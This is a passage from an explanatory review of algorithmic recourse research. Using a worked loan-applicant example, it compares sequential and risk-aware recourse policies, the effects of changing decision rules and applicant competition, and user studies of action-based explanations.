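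Dana gains nothing when other applicants get different advice, although Panagiotou and Ntoutsi see the greater variety as an improvement. If one action is easiest for everyone, a good policy should recommend it to everyone. But low variety is a useful warning that the policy may rely on a shortcut through the decision model, such as one feature that flips almost any decision.

The second reward may also encourage delay, because at every step it gives points for being closer to acceptance than the original record was. A program that raises the probability of acceptance from 0.1 to 0.4 and stays there earns 3 points per step, minus the distance, while acceptance earns 5 points once and ends the run. This could explain why the policies changed so many more features. Rewarding only the progress since the previous step would remove the incentive. FASTAR's reward doesn't have this problem. It discounts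 later rewards by 1 per cent per step, so delaying acceptance by a step loses 1 point, while a record that the model still rejects earns less than half a point.

Someone also has to choose the cost of each action. Beretta argues that no single cost function suits everyone, and presents Feature Space Navigator, an interactive tool in which people change features and judge which changes are plausible. A reinforcement learning method could use these judgements, but it would need either a policy that takes each person's costs as an input or new training for each person.

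### Average waits and long waits

A policy with a good average can also carry a serious risk. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, Dana's policy takes 22 months on average, still eight months less than saving alone. But there is a 15 per cent chance that the job search lasts more than 18 months, in which case saving from the start would have been quicker.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three policies for a refused loan applicant:

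- Buying a house changes only one feature, but each monthly attempt fails 70 per cent of the time, so it takes 3.3 months on average.
- Changing jobs takes only 1.5 months on average. It works 90 per cent of the time, but otherwise leaves the applicant unemployed, with a long recovery ahead.
- Studying part-time and then saving takes 2.2 months on average, and has a 98 per cent chance of success within three months.

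Minimising the number of changed features would select the house, and minimising the average would select the new job, but many applicants would prefer the third policy.

To describe such risks, Wu and colleagues borrow two measures from finance. Value at risk, at the 95 per cent level, is the cost that a person has a 95 per cent chance of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk is the average cost in the remaining cases. For Dana, in months:

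| Policy | Average | Value at risk | Conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and apply, half of attempts succeed | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Study and apply, one in ten succeeds | 22 | 41 | 51 |
| Save only | 30 | 30 | – |

Their method then looks for a policy with a low value of

$$\text{average cost} + \beta \times \text{standard deviation of the cost}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more caution. With one success in ten, the standard deviation of Dana's total is about 9.5 months. If $\beta$ is 0.5, studying and applying scores 22 + 4.7 = 26.7 and beats saving, which scores 30. If $\beta$ is 1, it scores 31.5 and saving wins. The method works backwards from the last step and adds the penalty at each one. This is fast, but it doesn't guarantee the best total.

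In tests on census data, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the average variance of the cost from 1.23 to 0.77, while the average cost rose only from 3.49 to 3.59. Larger values of $\beta$ did not always help. For one applicant in the German credit data, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the variance further but increased the value at risk from 5.0 to 5.4. With $\beta$ at 2, only 72 per cent of a sample from the census data reached the desired label within 12 steps, compared with 99.5 per cent with no penalty for variation.

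Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the endpoints in advance. They generated ten counterfactuals per person with DiCE and looked for the policy with the lowest average cost that used only those as goals. For 100 people under 30 in the census data, the success rate fell from 99.7 to 77.4 per cent and the average cost rose from 4.89 to 5.70. On German credit, the success rate hardly changed, but the average cost rose from 1.53 to 2.22. This is good evidence against choosing the endpoint first, because DiCE had no information about which changes were likely to fail.

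The policies also had a higher average cost for women in the census data (4.56) than for men (2.84). Wu and colleagues used the same action costs and success rates for everyone, so the gap comes from the decision model and people's starting records. In reality, success rates could also differ between women and men.

In all these tests, a failed action leaves the person in the same state. The tests therefore measure the risk of having to try again, but not the more serious risk of ending up worse off. In the opening example, a person could lose a job by trying to change it, but that can't happen in these tests.

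### Steps that fall short

An action can also succeed only in part, as when Dana aims for savings of 10 and reaches 9. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues present a method for this called ROSE. It assumes that each step misses its target by a random amount, and that larger steps tend to miss by more. The variance of the error at step $i$ is

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\lVert a_i \rVert}{u}\,\sigma^2$$

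where $\lVert a_i \rVert$ is the size of the step, $u$ is the size of a standard step and $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a standard step. Errors towards common combinations of features are more likely than errors towards rare ones. The next step begins from wherever the person has ended up, so the errors accumulate.

ROSE trains its policy with the same algorithm as FASTAR but gives the large reward only when the decision model accepts the record and fewer than a quarter of simulated attempts to reach it end in refusal. This pushes the policy away from endpoints that lie just across the decision boundary.

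Xuan and colleagues simulated 1,000 imperfect attempts at each recommendation. On census data, 51 per cent of attempts to follow FASTAR's recommendations ended in refusal, against 4 per cent for ROSE. On German credit, the figures were 51 and 23 per cent. However, ROSE found a recommendation for only 71 per cent of the German credit applicants, against 93 per cent for FASTAR. Multiplying the share of applicants who received a recommendation by the share of attempts that succeeded gives the share of all applicants who would succeed, which is about 55 per cent for ROSE and 46 per cent for FASTAR. For DiCE it is 68 per cent, though DiCE changed nearly eight features on average and ROSE changed about two.

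ROSE had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of error that the test used. The test also followed a fixed list of actions without consulting the policy again after each step. A person who could get new advice along the way might need a much smaller safety margin.

Suppose each round of Save adds 1 to Dana's savings on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and normally distributed errors. If she saves for exactly five rounds, she has a 50 per cent chance of reaching 10. Adding a sixth round as a margin raises this to 98 per cent but always takes 36 months. If she instead checks her balance after each round and stops once she has 10, she is sure to reach it and takes about 33 months on average. A margin is more useful when she can't correct a shortfall, for example if the lender allows only one new application.

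### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations require the probability that each action will succeed. Wu and colleagues set these probabilities by hand, such as 0.5 for moving into a professional job and 0.9 for finishing a bachelor's degree. Caution also reduced the variance when they tried a second set. An individual recommendation can be more sensitive to the probabilities. For example, Dana should take the course if 10 per cent of attempts to change job succeed, but not if 5 per cent do, and a guess could easily be wrong by that much.

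*Follow the Herd* describes a model that uses histories of how people's records changed to estimate $p(x' \mid x)$, the probability that someone with record $x$ will next have record $x'$. It sets the cost of the change in proportion to $-\log p(x' \mid x)$, the same weight that makes the shortest path through yearly customer records the most probable one.

The histories in its tests are wholly or partly artificial. In the loan dataset, for example, a program generated 30 years of each person's life from rules the researchers wrote. The tests can therefore show whether the model recovers patterns from such data, but not whether real histories contain enough information.

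As with yearly customer records, the probability also covers people who never tried to change anything. Suppose that each month a fifth of the people with Dana's certificate apply for better jobs, and half of those succeed. In the data, 10 per cent of them would move to a higher income each month. A planner that used this figure would predict 22 months for her instead of 14. To correct this, someone would have to record who applied as well as who moved to a higher income.

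### Turning a policy into a program

A neural network can recommend an action without any explanation. De Toni, Lepri and Passerini (2022), in *Synthesizing explainable counterfactual policies for algorithmic recourse with program synthesis*, convert a learned policy into a short program that people can read.

They first train a network together with a tree search. Each action has preconditions and consists of a function and an amount, such as "change income" and 500. The network suggests promising actions, which the search uses to find successful sequences, and the network then learns to imitate the search. De Toni, Lepri and Passerini later named this method FARE and report that it makes orders of magnitude fewer calls to the decision model than existing methods.

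They then build the program in three steps:

1. Make a node for each function, plus one for the start and one for stopping.
2. Collect successful sequences from the trained system. At each node, store the states people were in and the actions that came next.
3. At each node, train a small decision tree to predict the next action from the person's state.

To advise someone, the program moves from node to node and prints the tests that led to each action. De Toni and colleagues needed only 300 sampled sequences per dataset to build such programs for their comparison with PEAR. For Dana's policy, the result might look like this:

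```
Start:       if certificate = no    → Study
Study:       always                 → Change job
Change job:  if income < 50         → Change job
             if income ≥ 50         → Save
Save:        always                 → stop
```

Dana could follow this program herself, and a lender's staff could check it for mistakes. But the original method would probably not produce the line that sends her back to Change job. De Toni and colleagues treat every action as certain to work, so their sequences contain no failed attempts to learn from. Their search also penalises repeated use of the same function, but looking for a job requires repeated attempts.

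A printed reason such as "Change job, because income is below 50" gives the condition under which the program recommends the action, but it doesn't explain why a new job would help. If most people in the sampled sequences who changed jobs happened to be over 30, the tree might test for age instead, and the program would print that as the reason. The program also runs without querying the decision model, so its advice would stay the same if the lender changed its rule.

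### What to show the applicant

A policy covers every state an applicant might reach, but most of those states will never matter to any one applicant. A lender could show Dana the most likely sequence, a plan with branches, or only the next step.

The most likely sequence is easy to read, but it tends to be too optimistic. In Dana's case, the first attempt always succeeds in this sequence, because any later success requires at least one failure first. Even if each attempt has only a 10 per cent chance of working, the most likely sequence takes 13 months, while the average is 22. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing several probable outcomes as lines whose length shows the cost and whose thickness shows the probability.

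A plan with branches reflects possible failures more accurately but can quickly become too large. Ten actions that can each succeed or fail allow up to 1,024 different histories. Loops such as "apply until someone hires you" keep the plan short, and it doesn't need a branch where the advice would be the same whether the action succeeds or fails.

Showing only the next step is the simplest option, and it lets the lender adjust its advice each time the applicant comes back. But Dana could spend 3,000 on a course without knowing that every later step depends on an employer. She needs to see the odds before she pays, since she can't get the money back.

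For Dana, a short combination would probably work best, though only user studies can establish what applicants prefer. The lender could tell her to take the course and then apply for better-paid jobs every month until someone hires her. It could add that about half of attempts succeed, so she has a 75 per cent chance of getting the loan within 14 months and a 97 per cent chance within 17. It should ask her to come back if five attempts fail, because the estimate of one half is then probably wrong for her.

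## Plans when the decision rule changes

In month 13 of her quickest plan, Dana has a better job, savings of 5 and a score of 64. If the lender has raised its threshold from 60 to 65 by then, it refuses her again, although she has completed the plan. One more round of Save brings her score to 70, and the lender approves her in month 19.

A generator checks a plan against the decision model in use on the day of the query. That is usually good enough for advice that takes a week to follow, but a plan that takes a year or more gives the lender time to change its model. Verma and colleagues cite a gap of 12 to 18 months between updates. At that rate, if Dana starts her 13-month plan at a random point between two updates, there is at least a 72 per cent chance (13/18) that the model will be updated before she finishes. If she saves for 30 months instead, at least one update is certain during that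 time.

The table shows how long her two plans would take if the decision rule changed before she applied, assuming she adds rounds of Save until the lender approves her.

| Change | Study, Change job, Save | Save only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 30 months |
| Threshold rises to 65 | 19 months | 48 months |
| Threshold rises steadily by 5 a year | 19 months | never |
| Savings count once instead of twice | 19 months | 90 months |
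| Lender requires 24 months in the job | 31 months | 30 months |

Neither plan is safer against every change. Taking the course protects Dana if the lender requires more money, but staying in her old job is slightly quicker if the lender requires more time in the job.

A plan can also fail when the lender's rule stays the same, because the applicant's circumstances change or other applicants compete for the same loans.

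### When the applicant's circumstances drift

Dana's plan assumes that she saves 3 in her first six months in the new job. If her rent goes up and she saves only 0.5, her score is 59 and the lender refuses her under the original rule.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem by keeping the decision model fixed and letting people's features move over time. In their simplest example, a single feature follows the equation

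$$X^t = \alpha X^{t-1} + m(t) + U^t$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the previous value that carries over, $m(t)$ is a trend and $U^t$ is random noise. If the trend is downward, the change a person needs to make grows with the time they take to make it. Advice that is just sufficient today will be insufficient later.

Without a trend, advice for a group of similar people stays optimal however long they take to act on it. But advice for one individual depends on chance events that haven't happened yet, and De Toni and colleagues prove that it cannot be optimal unless the process has no randomness.

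One method uses a forecast to sample records that the applicant might have by the time the action takes effect. It finds the sampled record for which the current advice works worst and adjusts the advice to work for that record too. It repeats this until the advice works for all the sampled records or stops improving.

On loan data, the forecasting method's success rate fell from 82 per cent at time step 50 to 72 per cent at step 100. Over the same steps, the success rate of a causal method with a small safety margin but no forecast fell from 86 to 7 per cent. Income had a trend in these data, and only the forecasting method recommended acting on it.

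The 72 per cent is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 41 points, and the advantage was less clear on other datasets. On census data, one method without a forecast succeeded 97 per cent of the time at step 100. On reoffending data, the forecast underestimated the trend, and the forecasting method ended at 78 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a simpler one. De Toni and colleagues also added artificial trends to the datasets, because banks rarely share their records of repeat applicants.

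The lender's own decisions can cause drift too. *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (Gumucio and Zhang, 2026) simulates lending in which repaying a loan improves a person's record and defaulting worsens it, so early decisions affect later ones. The paper's method, SCARF, gives each person a series of changes to make over several decisions, within a total budget, and is designed to keep the gaps between social groups small. On artificial data and on extended credit-card data from Taiwan, it reduced long-term gaps more than most alternatives.

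Gumucio and Zhang also prove that spreading effort over time is never worse than saving it all for the last step. This result supports plans only under strong assumptions. Extra effort must never do harm, but Dana's course lowers her score at first. Extra effort must also bring diminishing returns, but half a certificate is worth nothing. The proof also assumes that a person's record stays exactly the same if they do nothing, which isn't true even in Gumucio and Zhang's own simulated data. SCARF also works out every step from the person's first record, so it cannot adjust the later steps if the early ones go badly.

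### When the lender retrains on people who followed the advice

Advice can itself cause a model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected applicant who gets the degree learns something about programming, but one who wants to look active on GitHub can use a tool that posts automatic updates every day.

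Suppose 80 of 100 applicants with busy accounts are qualified, and the company interviews anyone with at least a 60 per cent chance of being qualified. Another 100 people then follow the advice to be more active, but only 20 of them are qualified. When the company retrains its model on all 200, applicants with busy accounts have a 50 per cent chance of being qualified, so the company rejects them all. If only 25 people had followed the advice, five of them qualified, the figure would have been 85 out of 125, or 68 per cent, and the advice would still have worked.

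König and colleagues call a recourse method performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts the people the old one would have accepted, no matter how many of them followed the advice. They prove that this holds if, once a person's new features are known, knowing their action doesn't help predict whether they are qualified. The GitHub advice doesn't meet this condition, because someone who became active because of the advice is less likely to be qualified than someone who was active anyway. Advice can also fail if account activity only determines which action the generator recommends, since the action then provides information about the person's old record.

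König and colleagues propose recommending changes only to causes of the outcome, such as training, and not to its effects, such as account activity. In their comparison, ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse that aims to change the prediction often stopped working after the model was retrained. Causal recourse that aims to make the person qualified kept working in a wide range of settings.

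Dana's savings are hard to classify because they would help her repay the loan in a bad month but are also a sign of careful habits. If many applicants borrowed from relatives for the week of their application, savings would predict repayment less well, and the lender might start counting them once instead of twice. Dana's score in month 13 would then be 59, even though she had saved the money rather than borrowed it.

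Retraining also changes the next round of advice, which changes the data again. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines when this process stabilizes. In its model, a lender predicts a score as a weighted sum of features, and everyone makes the change that best balances a higher score against effort. The size of that change is proportional to the weights.

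A version with one feature shows what can happen. Suppose the true score is the feature plus random noise, so the first model gives the feature a weight of 1. Let the feature have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The advice leads everyone to raise it by $A$ times the current weight $w$. If this does nothing for their true scores, the best weight after retraining is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + A^2 w^2}$$

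With $A = 1$, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at about 0.68. With $A = 3$, it ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13, so a change that helps a lot under one model helps little under the next. If raising the feature raises the true score by the same amount, the weight stays at 1 and the advice keeps working.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that retraining also converges in the general case if people respond weakly enough to the advice. They also report that, in tests on credit data, accounting for causal effects produced models that give people less reason to manipulate their features. Their model predicts a score and has no accept-or-refuse threshold, so it doesn't show how many people would follow a lender's advice and still be refused before the weights converged.

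### When applicants compete for limited places

Dana's lender approves everyone who meets its rule, but a university with a fixed number of places can't, so its threshold is the score of the last person it admits. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulates this with 100 applicants. In each of 50 rounds, the ten with the highest scores succeed and leave, between 8 and 12 new people arrive, and everyone else gets advice on how to reach the latest threshold.

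If half of the 90 people who fail in the first round follow the advice exactly, 45 of them compete for ten places. At most 22 per cent of them can succeed, even if no newcomer does better.

Fonseca and colleagues measure recourse reliability, the share of people who reach the threshold they were given and then succeed. In one set of simulations, applicants either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability was close to zero when the advice was fairly easy to follow and at least nine new people arrived in each round. Yet the threshold barely moved, because so many people were tied at the same score. An institution that checked only whether its threshold had risen would miss the low reliability.

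In other simulations the threshold fell, so people who followed the advice succeeded but did more than they needed to. The applicants' features and the outcomes used to train the model were random numbers, so the results show how reliability can collapse but not how often it does.

The simulations in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* are more realistic because applicants can give up, wait before reapplying, or fail to make a change. Aiming for the latest threshold gave a reliability of about 40 per cent. The paper's method learns one policy that sets a higher target score, meant to last for $T$ rounds, and another that picks the easiest feature changes to reach it.

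A higher target is harder to reach. When the researchers held reliability at about 95 per cent, the share of people who completed the advice and reapplied fell as $T$ rose from one round to five. The paper describes its advice as guaranteed for $T$ rounds, but the guarantee rests on simulations, because the learning algorithm has not been proven to find a good policy.

Better advice also can't create more places. It can reduce the number of people who work towards a target without getting a place, but it succeeds partly by moving returning applicants ahead of new ones.

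### Adding a safety margin

Dana could protect herself against a higher threshold by aiming for a score of 70 from the start, which would take 19 months. As with a shortfall in her savings, a margin is worth much less if she can try again. She can apply in month 13 and save for longer only if the lender refuses her, which gets her the loan by month 19 under either threshold.

However, Zhou (2023) points out in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* that applicants who try again may have to pay a fee, and that in the United States a lender's credit check slightly lowers their credit score.

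De Toni and colleagues prove that any fixed margin will fail under some trend and delay. This result is modest, because a margin only has to withstand the changes that actually happen. On their loan data, a tenfold increase in the margin raised one method's success rate at step 100 from 7 to only 24 per cent. A larger margin can also be less safe, as on the census data, where the same increase reduced another method's success rate at step 50 from 98 to 54 per cent.

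Fixed margins also did worse than learned targets in the competition for places. Adding a constant to the latest threshold made advice more reliable, but at the same level of reliability, more people could complete the advice when a learned policy chose the target.

### New advice at each visit

If Dana used the interactive service that Verma and colleagues proposed and found in month 13 that the threshold was 65, the new advice would be to save for another six months.

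New advice has to start from her current situation. Suppose the lender announces the 24-month job requirement just after she finishes the course. Her current plan will now take 31 months in total, and saving from the beginning would have taken 30, so the course looks like a mistake. But she has already spent the money, so going back to saving in her old job would take another 48 months, while changing jobs will get her the loan in another 25.

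De Toni and colleagues warn that new advice may never catch up with a changing decision rule, because following the new advice also takes time. If the threshold rises by 5 a year, a service that used the greedy search would tell Dana to save at every visit. Her score would rise by only 4 a year in her old job, so she would fall further behind, whereas it would rise by 12 a year in the new job. The service therefore needs to plan ahead even if it updates its advice.

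Applicants may also return before they have finished. Zhou gives three reasons: they may be unable to do everything, they may hope that less will be enough, or they may think that a list of changes is a list of alternatives. In Zhou's model, the person completes a share $u$ of each numerical change, makes each categorical change with probability $u$, and then gets new advice. The effect on the total effort depends on how the generator chooses its targets:

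- It falls if the target is well past the decision boundary. Someone told to earn \$1,000 more a month may find that \$800 is enough.
- It doesn't rise if the generator always returns the nearest accepted record, or the nearest one on a fixed list. Moving part of the way towards the nearest target brings no other target closer by a larger amount, so the advice stays the same.
- It can rise if the generator uses an inexact search, because the new target may lie in a different direction.

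Zhou describes an applicant with \$20,000 in savings and \$2,000 in debt. A gradient-based generator sets a target of \$40,000 in savings and \$4,000 in debt. When the applicant is halfway there, the same generator changes the target to \$10,000 in savings and \$1,000 in debt. Halfway to the new target, the applicant is back at the start, and the cycle can continue forever.

Random search can also waste effort. Suppose an applicant starts midway between two targets, and the generator picks one at random each time, favouring the nearer one. If the applicant moves halfway to the chosen target each time, the chance of getting the same target again is 3/4, then 7/8, then 15/16 and so on. The chance of getting the same target every time is the product of these, about 0.58, so there is a 42 per cent chance that some later advice will undo earlier work. With five targets arranged around the applicant,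 the total effort is ten times that of going straight to one of them.

These are constructed cases, but Zhou found both gains and losses in tests with the DiCE library. On census data, partial completion increased total effort by up to 80 per cent with some settings. On German credit data, two of the three search methods required less total effort when people took smaller steps. Most people who completed at least 30 per cent of the advice in each round succeeded within the limit of 30 rounds, though few mortgage applicants would apply that many times.

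An exact planner gives consistent advice for a reason similar to the nearest-record generator's. After any step of a quickest plan, the remaining steps are still the quickest way to finish, as long as the rule and the catalogue stay the same. Dana would still get the advice "Change job, Save" after finishing the course.

Zhou suggests that applicants could choose to show the lender their earlier applications, which would help it avoid contradicting its own advice. After a rule change, however, the lender may need to contradict its old advice.

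Advice can also change because the lender learns more about the applicant. If Dana's lender had not yet asked how long she had been in her job, it might tell her to change jobs and apply as soon as her score reached 60. Once it had her full record, it would refuse her until she had been in the new job for six months.

*Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) presents a method for deciding which missing information to collect. The method first finds the smallest set of features that makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. From that set, it collects the features that seem likely to open up the most new ways to change the decision relative to their cost. On German credit data, it collected two features per person, compared with 15 or 16 for three existing methods, with comparable accuracy. On home-equity loan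 data, it collected four, compared with about 18. Much of this reduction comes from the method's design, because it collects features only from the chosen set, which contains just two of the 20 features in the German data.

They also test whether early advice still works once all the information is in. Using past cases, they look for a level of confidence at which the lender can stop asking questions while keeping the failure rate below a limit $\alpha$. They give a formula for how many cases this takes:

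$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha - \hat R_0)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong, and $\hat R_0$ is the lowest observed failure rate. If $\delta$ is 5 per cent and $\hat R_0$ is 10 per cent, a limit of 20 per cent requires 150 cases and a limit of 30 per cent requires 38.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu use those two limits, and both seem high for someone about to spend 3,000 on a course. The guarantee also assumes that the decision model stays the same. The method's questions cover only features in the lender's data, so they would not reveal that Dana's employer has frozen pay.

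### A promise from the lender

The lender could instead promise to judge applicants by the old rule if they complete their plan within a set period. Zhou mentions in passing a limit of six months, which would run out on the day Dana finished the course. A promise of 13 months would be enough only if her first attempt to change jobs succeeded. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, a promise of 18 months would leave time for six attempts and give her a 98 per cent chance of completing the plan in time.

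Such a promise moves the risk from the applicant to the lender, who may have to approve people its new model would refuse. A longer-lasting target in the competition for places instead makes applicants do more work. There is a good case for putting the risk on the lender, since it decides when to change its rule and can spread any losses over many loans. But if it changed the rule because too many people were defaulting, keeping the promise could also leave some applicants with debts they can't repay.

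The lender would have to keep the old model and a record of each person's plan, and limit the promise to actions that are hard to fake. König and colleagues' argument suggests that the promise should cover a certificate or a better job, which should help people repay, but not a bank balance on a single day, which they could raise by borrowing.

A promise works less well when places are limited. An institution with ten places cannot keep its promise to 45 people, and each place it reserves for a returning applicant is unavailable to new applicants.

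Advance notice would cost the lender much less. If it announced the 24-month job requirement before Dana enrolled, she could stay in her old job and get the loan after 30 months of saving, without paying for a course or depending on an employer to hire her.

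## Whether applicants need a plan, and who should write it

When a lender announces a rule change in advance, it gives Dana information and leaves the decision to her. It could treat a refusal the same way, by telling her what record it would have accepted and letting her work out how to achieve it.

### The case for stopping at the endpoint

Dana knows far more about her own life than the lender does. The lender has four facts about her, while she knows that her employer has frozen pay, whether she could stand six months of evening classes, and who might help with the fees. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the same change can be easy for one person and hard for another. An endpoint contains no claims about courses or employers and depends only on the decision model, which the lender does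 understand.

Applicants may also want to understand or contest a decision, and a plan can make that harder. Suppose the lender's threshold were 50 and it took 10 points off everyone in Dana's district. She would still be 10 points short, and "Study, Change job, Save" would still get her the loan, but the plan would not show the deduction, which she would most want to challenge. Barocas and colleagues make the same criticism of counterfactual explanations. An explanation that lists the easiest changes can hide that a decision depended largely on something like race, and can mislead people into thinking the result was under their control.

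The most serious objection is that a plan can lead someone to make major life decisions for the sake of a score. Barocas and colleagues describe a person who is thinking of changing jobs to get better health insurance. Advice to stay longer in the current job might help this person get the loan but still be bad for them overall. Dana's plan is even more demanding, since she has to take a course, leave her employer and then stay in the new job for at least six months. She, not the lender, bears the consequences if any of this turns out badly.

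Advice that gives only an endpoint, without the steps, is less detailed but still steers people. By telling Dana "Income 50", the lender directs Dana towards one of many ways to qualify, which it chose by comparing how much incomes and savings vary among other applicants.

### The case for a plan

Barocas and colleagues argue that a change in a feature often doesn't correspond to a single action. Someone who has to raise their income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each affects the rest of their record differently. If the lender also counts length of employment, a new job can lead to another refusal, as it would for Dana. An applicant who waits for a raise can qualify with less than the stated income, because their length of employment grows while they wait.

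Time can also change which advice is best, so distance and the number of changed features aren't enough to choose it. Suppose an applicant needs either \$5,000 more income or six more months in the job, and a raise would take six months of gruelling work. Barocas and colleagues note that the applicant might as well wait. But if the applicant needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job immediately, it may be better to mention income.

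So knowing her own life well isn't enough for Dana. If the lender told her only "income 50", she might work out that she needs the certificate, take the course and change jobs, but the lender would still refuse her on both tests.

The lender could prevent this without writing a plan. It could tell her to keep her savings at 5 and to wait until she has been in any new job for six months. Ustun and colleagues, and later Barocas and colleagues, warn that people may otherwise change a feature the explanation leaves out. A fuller endpoint like this would probably be enough for many applicants.

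Applicants who cannot work out the steps alone would need a plan. Only one of the six possible orders of Dana's steps gets her the loan, and it begins with a step that lowers her score. An applicant with a relative in banking might work out that order in an evening, while someone who has just moved to the country might not know that the course exists. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, quote a worry from the philosophical literature that the people who most often need recourse may have the least time, energy, money and social connections to pursue it. Those shortages also make a long plan harder to carry out, but an applicant who is given a plan doesn't have to devise it too.

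The case for a plan is therefore strongest when the steps are slow, their order matters and the applicant has nobody to ask, and weak when the endpoint is itself a single action, such as paying \$790 off the card.

### Fitting the advice to the applicant

A good plan for Dana depends on facts that the lender doesn't have. Barocas and colleagues argue that collecting them would lead to an "autonomy paradox". To respect people's choices, the lender would need to know about their health, families and plans for the future, but collecting this information would take away some of the privacy that autonomy depends on. It could also change how people behave. If lenders read social media, for example, people might choose or hide their friends with their credit in mind.

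Barocas and colleagues admit that giving up information can leave a person freer. People tell their lawyers private things and let them make important decisions, and few would call that a loss of autonomy. But a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interests, and a lender has no such duty to an applicant.

One reply is to ask applicants only for what the search needs. In PEAR, people choose between plans without explaining why one suits them better. Budde and colleagues ask their questions before the generator produces anything, so that it doesn't begin with advice the person can't follow. In their simplest version, people sort features into those they can and can't act on, so Dana could rule out a pay rise without saying anything about her employer. People can also rank the features by difficulty or score each one.

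Budde and colleagues tested how much these answers restrict the search, using artificial loan data with four features that people can normally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They used an exact method with full knowledge of the causal model to search for recourse that would leave each person's record at least as plausible as before.

| Features the person can act on | People for whom the exact method found recourse |
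|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

A faster method based on neural networks still succeeded for 83.6 per cent of people with one feature, but only 25.8 per cent of its recommendations led to a record as plausible as the original. Budde and colleagues drew the preferences at random, so we can't infer from these figures how many real applicants are this restricted. But the results show that a system can appear to offer recourse to nearly everyone only because nobody has asked what people can do.

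Rankings were much less restrictive. The exact method again found recourse for 95.9 per cent of people. It still recommended acting on the least-liked feature for 44.3 per cent of users, compared with 61.4 per cent when it ignored the rankings. That advice is acceptable if the feature is only unpleasant to change but useless if the user can't change it, so a questionnaire has to distinguish the two cases.

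It should ask about actions as well as features. "Could you get a raise from your present employer?" is a better question than "Can you change your income?". If Dana marked income as impossible to change because of the pay freeze, an ordinary generator would also rule out the better-paid job, leaving her to save for 30 months. A causal method could still allow her income to rise as a result of the certificate, but only if its model included that link.

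Asking more questions takes time, and people may not enjoy it. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* uses an invented lending task to compare an interface that guides people with questions with one that lets them try out changes freely. The results suggest that people may find the guided version more efficient but feel less free to experiment. Spending more time on the free version tended to make it less attractive to them, while spending more time on the guided version seemed to make it more attractive.

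### What user studies have found

Researchers long had little evidence about what applicants want. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that researchers had tested only 21 per cent of them on users and had compared only 7 per cent with another method in a user study.

Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, directly tested advice about actions. They recruited 70 people online and kept the 54 who gave serious reasons for their answers. Each participant saw 15 loan decisions and ranked three explanations of each. One explanation gave only the counterfactual, such as the income the customer would have needed. Another added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general action,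 such as reducing total debt.

Of the 810 first choices, 396 (49 per cent) were for the specific action, 214 (26 per cent) for the general one and 200 (25 per cent) for the counterfactual alone. Six of the 15 decisions were approvals, which slightly lowered the overall support for actions. In the nine refusals, the shares were 55, 25 and 20 per cent.

However, the participants were playing loan officers choosing what to send a customer, and they might have felt differently about receiving it. In one case, the customer's income was too low and the advice was to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion, which is the kind of advice Dana's plan includes. Some participants called this advice "condescending". First choices in this case were split almost evenly, with 20 for the specific action, 19 for the counterfactual and 15 for the general action.

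The explanations also suggested single actions or types of action, so the study didn't test ordered plans. It measured only preference, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2021 paper for the claim that counterfactuals don't tell people how to act and so give them limited agency. The 2021 paper does argue this, but its experiment didn't measure what anyone was able to do. The tool paper also cites it for the principle that advice should not be condescending, but the evidence for that was a set of comments about that one case. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) describes the evidence more accurately. It lists the 2021 work among existing user studies, but says that few studies have examined whether people would accept and act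 on the advice.

In the 2024 paper by Singh and colleagues, 165 participants judged explanations of loan decisions or of predictions that an employee would resign. In direct comparisons, participants found advice with actions more "actionable" than counterfactuals. A separate group rated each explanation on seven questions. Advice with actions scored higher on whether people could break an action into explicit steps, but the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly on whether people could identify at least one feasible action. One participant assumed that an average person would know how to improve a credit score. This is good support for giving only the endpoint in familiar cases, and the result about explicit steps supports giving a plan in others.

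Tominaga and colleagues made the situation more realistic by using people's own details. They recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, refused all of them in an invented application, and showed each person five altered versions of their profile. The size of the change had no significant effect on whether people accepted the advice as a reasonable explanation, but their willingness to act on it was highest for the smallest changes, then fell and levelled off. The altered profiles came from other people, so some of the advice was extreme, such as going from employee to president of the company. A plan might make a large change seem more manageable, but the study didn't show participants any plans.

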